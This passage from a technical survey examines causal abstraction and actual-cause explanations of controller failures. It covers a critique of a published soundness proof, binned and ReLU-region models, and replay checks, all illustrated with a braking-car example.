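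Their voting example shows how this can happen. Two advertisements may influence 99 voters, who are split into three groups of 33. The high-level model records only each group's total and who won. An intervention on an advertisement has an equivalent in that model. Setting voter 3 to "yes" does not, because it limits the first group's total to between 1 and 33, which neither fixes the total nor leaves it unrestricted. Beckers and Halpern therefore give each model a set of allowed interventions. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses these sets to keep only the interventions that the high-level model can express.

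A strong abstraction must allow every intervention on the high-level variables. In a constructive abstraction, the analyst divides the low-level variables into blocks and calculates each high-level variable from one block. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) includes an additional block for the variables that the high-level model ignores. According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), Beckers and Halpern conjectured, in effect, that every strong abstraction is constructive. If they are right, an analyst who wants to be able to intervene on every high-level variable can't calculate two of them from the same low-level variable. Using both spare distance and speed as high-level variables would break this rule, since both depend on the car's speed.

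The 10 m table fails the two-route test. Each entry is the controller's response at the centre of the cell, so changing the entry for 20 to 30 m corresponds to changing the real controller's response at exactly 25 m. This change prevents the collision in the table but has no effect in the real controller, because the car's readings go from 26.2 m to 24.8 m and never equal 25 m. The verdict test of Lu and colleagues does not detect this because it compares the two controllers only when nobody intervenes.

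Even an exact abstraction doesn't preserve actual causes completely. If a high-level change prevents the failure, some corresponding low-level change does too, but it may not be minimal. Suppose a table entry stands for the controller's responses at all distances from 20 to 30 m, and changing the entry means making the controller brake at all of them. The entry can be a minimal cause in the table even though, in the real system, changing only the response at 24.8 m would prevent the failure. An abstraction can also miss causes. A single voter's choice could be a cause in the detailed model of the election, but the high-level model couldn't express it.

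### A soundness theorem and its proof

Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour point out that this earlier work doesn't relate actual causes in the simple model to those in the detailed one. They establish such a relation by proving that any cause their search finds, using a sample of the runs and a model with merged states, is also a cause in the full set of runs.

AC1 and AC2(a) carry over easily, because they only require certain runs to exist.

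The difficulty is AC2(b), which has the form "for every run, if P then Q". P means that the run contains the cause with no failure before it, agrees with the failing run on the variables Z, and differs from it on the variables W. Q means that the run eventually fails. The printed proof is meant to derive a contradiction from the assumption that AC2(b) is false in the full set. That assumption implies that some run satisfies P but never fails. The proof instead uses a run that doesn't satisfy P and does fail.

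Such a run is not a counterexample to AC2(b), so ruling it out proves nothing. Such runs are also ordinary, since any run that fails without the suspected cause is one, but the argument would imply that none can exist. The error appears in the longer version of the paper. A later version by Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, deposited with the US National Science Foundation, repeats the theorem and refers readers to the longer version for the proof.

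A correct proof would start with a real exception to AC2(b) and show that it is still an exception after merging. This requires merging to preserve whether the cause and the failure hold in each state, as well as the agreement on Z and the difference on W. If merging erased the difference on W, AC2(b) would no longer apply to the merged run, and the exception would go unnoticed.

The paper's assumption about merging doesn't provide this. It applies only to two states that agree on Z but whose next states differ on Z, and it requires the merged model to preserve both the agreement and the difference. The runs that matter for AC2(b) agree with the failing run on Z at every step, so the assumption never applies to them.

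Their program's rule against merging states that lead to different outcomes is more useful. An exception to AC2(b) avoids the failure and the original run doesn't, so the rule would stop the program from merging states from one with states from the other. A proof based on this rule could probably work if it also covered whether the cause is true in each merged state.

The faulty proof doesn't make the reported causes wrong. In the experiments, AC2(b) holds trivially because failure depends on variables in Z, so the theorem is true there no matter what the program merges. Anyone who replaces AC2(b) with a stricter condition will need a new proof.

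### Models learned from binned runs

An analyst who has no equations for the system can learn a model from many simulated runs. She divides each continuous quantity into bins and records how often the runs in each bin fail. To explain a failure, she looks for the nearest bin in which success is likely.

Suppose she simulates the braking car at many speeds, from starting distances spread evenly along the road, and sorts the speeds into bins 1 m/s wide. The car always stops at speeds up to 13.46 m/s and always hits the barrier above 13.86 m/s. In between, the result depends on where its readings fall. The recorded run is in the 14–15 m/s bin, where every run ends in a collision. In the 13–14 m/s bin, only about 34% do. According to the model, then, the crash probably wouldn't have happened at 13 to 14 m/s, but a car at 13.9 m/s always crashes.

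The 34% also depends on which speeds the simulator drew. If most of the speeds in the bin had been close to 14 m/s, the same bin would have looked dangerous. Beckers and Halpern object similarly to the definition by Rubenstein and colleagues, which compares probabilities, because some distributions can hide a difference between two models that any single case would reveal.

Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour use ranges of failure probability for merged states, and such ranges would also work for bins. The range for the bin from 13 to 14 m/s would be 0 to 100%, so the analyst would know to divide that bin.

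### Stand-ins for a perception network

Cells and bins work for a distance sensor, but not for a camera, whose images have far too many values. Some researchers therefore replace the camera and its perception network with a simple function that estimates the network's output.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) does this for a car that keeps to its lane and a robot that drives between rows of corn. For the car, the network takes an image and outputs the distance from the centre of the lane and the difference in heading. The stand-in takes the true values and returns a set of possible outputs. Linear regression on simulated images determines the centre of each set, with different coefficients in different parts of the state space. Each set is as large as it can be while still keeping the whole system safe. A program-analysis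 tool then checks the controller with the stand-in in place of the network.

This proves safety for the stand-in, but for the real network, Hsieh and colleagues only measure how often its outputs fall within the sets. With finer divisions of the state space and a narrower range of conditions, that share can exceed 90%, but it is low in some parts of the state space.

The stand-in is safe by construction, so it can't reproduce the crash an analyst wants to explain. Its centre is also an average over many images, so it doesn't show the network's error on a single image, which may be what caused the crash.

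The sets could still help her locate that error, although Hsieh and colleagues don't use them this way. If the rest of the model is right and the car starts from a state that the proof covers, any run that ends in a crash must include at least one report outside its set.

Suppose the braking car uses a neural network to estimate its distance to the barrier from camera images, and brakes when the estimate is 26 m or less. With perfect estimates it always stops in time. At 25.8 m it has to brake immediately, so any estimate up to 26 m is safe. If the network estimates 26.3 m, the car coasts, begins to brake at 24.4 m and hits the barrier at 0.9 m/s. This error of 0.5 m puts the estimate outside the safe set, although an error of 3 m at a distance of 40 m would not.

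But a report outside its set isn't necessarily the cause. Hsieh and colleagues attribute the poor matches partly to the strong requirement used to calculate the sets, which can exclude harmless reports. To check whether a suspected report is the cause, the analyst should correct it and run the rest again. The method also assumes that the controller is safe with perfect perception, so it can't be used for the original braking car, whose threshold is wrong even when its sensor is accurate.

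### Using the network's own regions as cells

Many networks divide their inputs into exact cells by themselves. A neuron with the common ReLU activation outputs max(w·x + b, 0), so it is either off, with output 0, or on, with an output that is linear in its inputs. The whole network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. Each pattern of on and off neurons therefore corresponds to a region of inputs with flat borders, where the analyst can calculate the network's response exactly.

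Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use these regions to explain a controller's decisions. They say that most earlier explanations rely on a distilled copy of the network, a simpler model trained to imitate it, which may not make the same decisions as the original. They also claim that such a copy necessarily performs much worse. That claim is too strong, because the copies that Samadi's group trained on the highway task earned about as much reward as the networks they imitated.

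To explain why the network chose an action, the method

1. runs the network on the input and notes which neurons are on;
2. writes the corresponding region as a list of linear inequalities;
3. adds the inequalities under which the chosen action scores higher than every other;
4. removes every inequality that the others already imply.

The last step uses a linear program to find the largest value that the left-hand side of an inequality can reach when only the other inequalities apply. If this value is still within its limit, the inequality is redundant.

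Suppose the braking car's network scores braking at a constant 4 and coasting at max(z − 20, 0), where z is the measured distance. The car brakes if the scores are equal. At 24.8 m the neuron is on, so the region is z > 20. Coasting scores higher if z − 20 > 4, so z > 24. This makes z > 20 redundant, so the explanation is "because the distance was more than 24 m". This is exactly the controller's threshold, which none of the grids in the table above produced.

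The explanation is exact, but it can be narrower than the behaviour it explains. If the score for coasting has a second term, max(z − 24.5, 0), the network still coasts at every distance above 24 m. But at 24.8 m both neurons are on, and the method's explanation becomes "because the distance was more than 24.5 m", although the action is the same on both sides of 24.5 m. This happens because the final step removes only inequalities that don't affect the shape of the region, so it can keep a border that doesn't affect the decision. To correct this, an analyst can check whether neighbouring regions lead to the same action and join them if they do.

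A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ regions. Far fewer occur in practice, but listing them all is generally infeasible, even for small networks. Woods and colleagues therefore explain why the network did not choose another action by searching outward from the region that contains the input. They move to neighbouring regions, each reached by switching one neuron, until they find one where the network chooses the other action. But the number of neurons switched doesn't measure the distance between inputs, so the first region they find may not contain the smallest input change that leads to the other action.

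The method needs the network's weights, and every layer except the output must be linear apart from ReLU. It explains only the network's decision. The car's motion and the 0.1 s between decisions lie outside the network, so even exact regions can't show whether braking at 24.8 m would have been early enough to avoid the collision. An analyst could use the regions as the cells of her table and then run the simulator as before.

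### Checking an explanation

The first check is to replay the run, at first with no changes, on the most detailed version of the system available. If this replay doesn't end in the recorded failure, the simulator lacks something that mattered, such as noise, a delay or part of the controller's internal state, and its counterfactual runs are poor evidence until the analyst finds what is missing.

She then makes the change the explanation suggests and lets the real controller continue from there. If the failure persists, the supposed cause came from the simplification, not the system. If it disappears, she should undo parts of the change to see which were needed. Making the real controller brake between 20 and 30 m, as the 10 m table suggests, stops the car 4.5 m short of the barrier. Making it brake only between 24 and 30 m has the same result, because the unmodified controller already starts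 braking at 24 m. The explanation included the range from 20 to 24 m only because the table's cells are 10 m wide.

Next, she should repeat the analysis with finer cells and with shifted cells of the same size. If the 10 m cells shift by 5 m, putting their borders at 5, 15 and 25 m, the table begins to brake at 25 m and the collision disappears. When the verdict changes like this, the error from the cells is larger than the margin by which the run failed, and she can't trust a cause from either version. If the cells shift by 4 m instead, a border falls on the threshold, the collision persists, and the cause becomes coasting at 24 to 34 m. With the original cells, the cause was coasting at 20 to 30 m, so the two grids together support only the overlap, 24 to 30 m, as the range to blame.

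Very fine cells shrink the blamed range towards the single reading from the recorded run. With cells of 0.3125 m, the cause is coasting at 24.6875 to 25 m. Changing that entry prevents the recorded collision, but a car that starts 20 cm closer reads 24.6 m, which is outside the changed cell, and hits the barrier. With cells of 1.25 m, the corresponding repair prevents both collisions. If the blamed range keeps shrinking with the cells, the analyst has found a decision in one run and needs runs from other starting points to find the fault in the rule.

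She can test the effect of time by shortening the simulator's step while keeping the controller's interval fixed. If the result changes, it came from an inaccurate calculation of the motion. If she doesn't know the controller's interval, she has to vary that too and report only the causes that persist. She should also shift the timing slightly, for example by moving the starting point. Braking at step 10 fails to prevent the collision by only 2 cm, so starting the car at 59.78 m instead of 59.8 m would have made step 10 a but-for cause too. A cause that appears or disappears under such a small shift is poor evidence that the original decision was a bad one.

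The last check is to list other explanations and test them in the same way. Replays confirm that braking at 24.8 m, a threshold of 25 m or brakes of 4.2 m/s² would each have prevented the collision. The first explanation may still be true, but replay alone can't identify the fault. The analyst can then compare each part with its specification. If the manufacturer promised brakes of 4 m/s², the brakes met their specification and the controller was at fault, because it waited until 24 m when such brakes need 24.5 m. If the manufacturer promised 4.5 m/s², the car would have needed only 21.8 m, so the threshold was adequate and the brakes were at fault.
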